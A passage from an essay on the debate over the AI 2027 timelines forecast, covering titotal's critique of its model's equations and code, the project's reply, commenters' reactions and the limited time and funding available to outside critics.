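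Later that year the project published a longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which thanked him for finding a few mistakes, disagreed with most of his criticisms and announced the project's forthcoming model, based on the computation needed for an automated programmer. In a summary on its own site, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the project wrote that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. It compared its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help people prepare even though nobody expects the games to predict the war.

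This is a fair defence of building a model, but titotal complained mainly about how people used it. He feared that casual readers would see the graphs and assume that the date was a well-founded extrapolation from data. One commenter had never relied much on the technical part, but took the authors' intuitions seriously because they had a good record. He or she still found the marketing somewhat misleading, because it suggested that the forecasts came directly from the research, which had only informed them. Another thought the model had always been a check on whether the story was plausible, never its source.

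A third commenter pointed out that the extreme uncertainty titotal recommends should include the possibility of superhuman coders in 2027. Titotal's critique leaves that possibility open but removes much of the apparent evidence for giving it a probability as high as 25% to 40%.

### What each critic lacked

Thorstad had time, training, and a salary that didn't depend on his conclusions, but he lacked a journal whose editors thought his opponents worth answering. Those opponents mostly write and argue online, and they have said little about his peer-reviewed papers.

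titotal had no trouble finding a publisher or readers. He posted the critique on his own blog and two forums, and votes on the Effective Altruism Forum gave it a score of 286. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz analysed it in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, where he thanked titotal for the substance but thought he sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Mowshowitz also objected to the word "bad" in the title. titotal had complained in 2024 that rude criticism gets more attention than careful work, and his own careful work carried a blunt headline.

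The physicist titotal said that he was no expert on AI, but the faults he found were in equations and code, where his experience of modelling was the relevant skill. Others could have found them first, because the authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it, and anyone could download the roughly 300 lines of code. The blogger who wrote *The practical value of flawed models* ran the simulation and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but missed how strange the curve was and several other problems that titotal found.

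The critic titotal lacked time. At $50 an hour, the bounty would pay for ten hours of work, while Open Philanthropy's contract for the superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith had cost 22 times as much per reviewer. He wrote a thorough structural critique of one supplement without any promise of payment, so that kind of reply doesn't strictly require a salary. But when Lifland released a revised model with new equations for researchers, computing power and accumulated knowledge, titotal wrote that he had neither the time nor the motivation to dig into them until someone explained them. Lifland didn't closely examine titotal's objections to the research speed-ups because they mostly concerned the old version.
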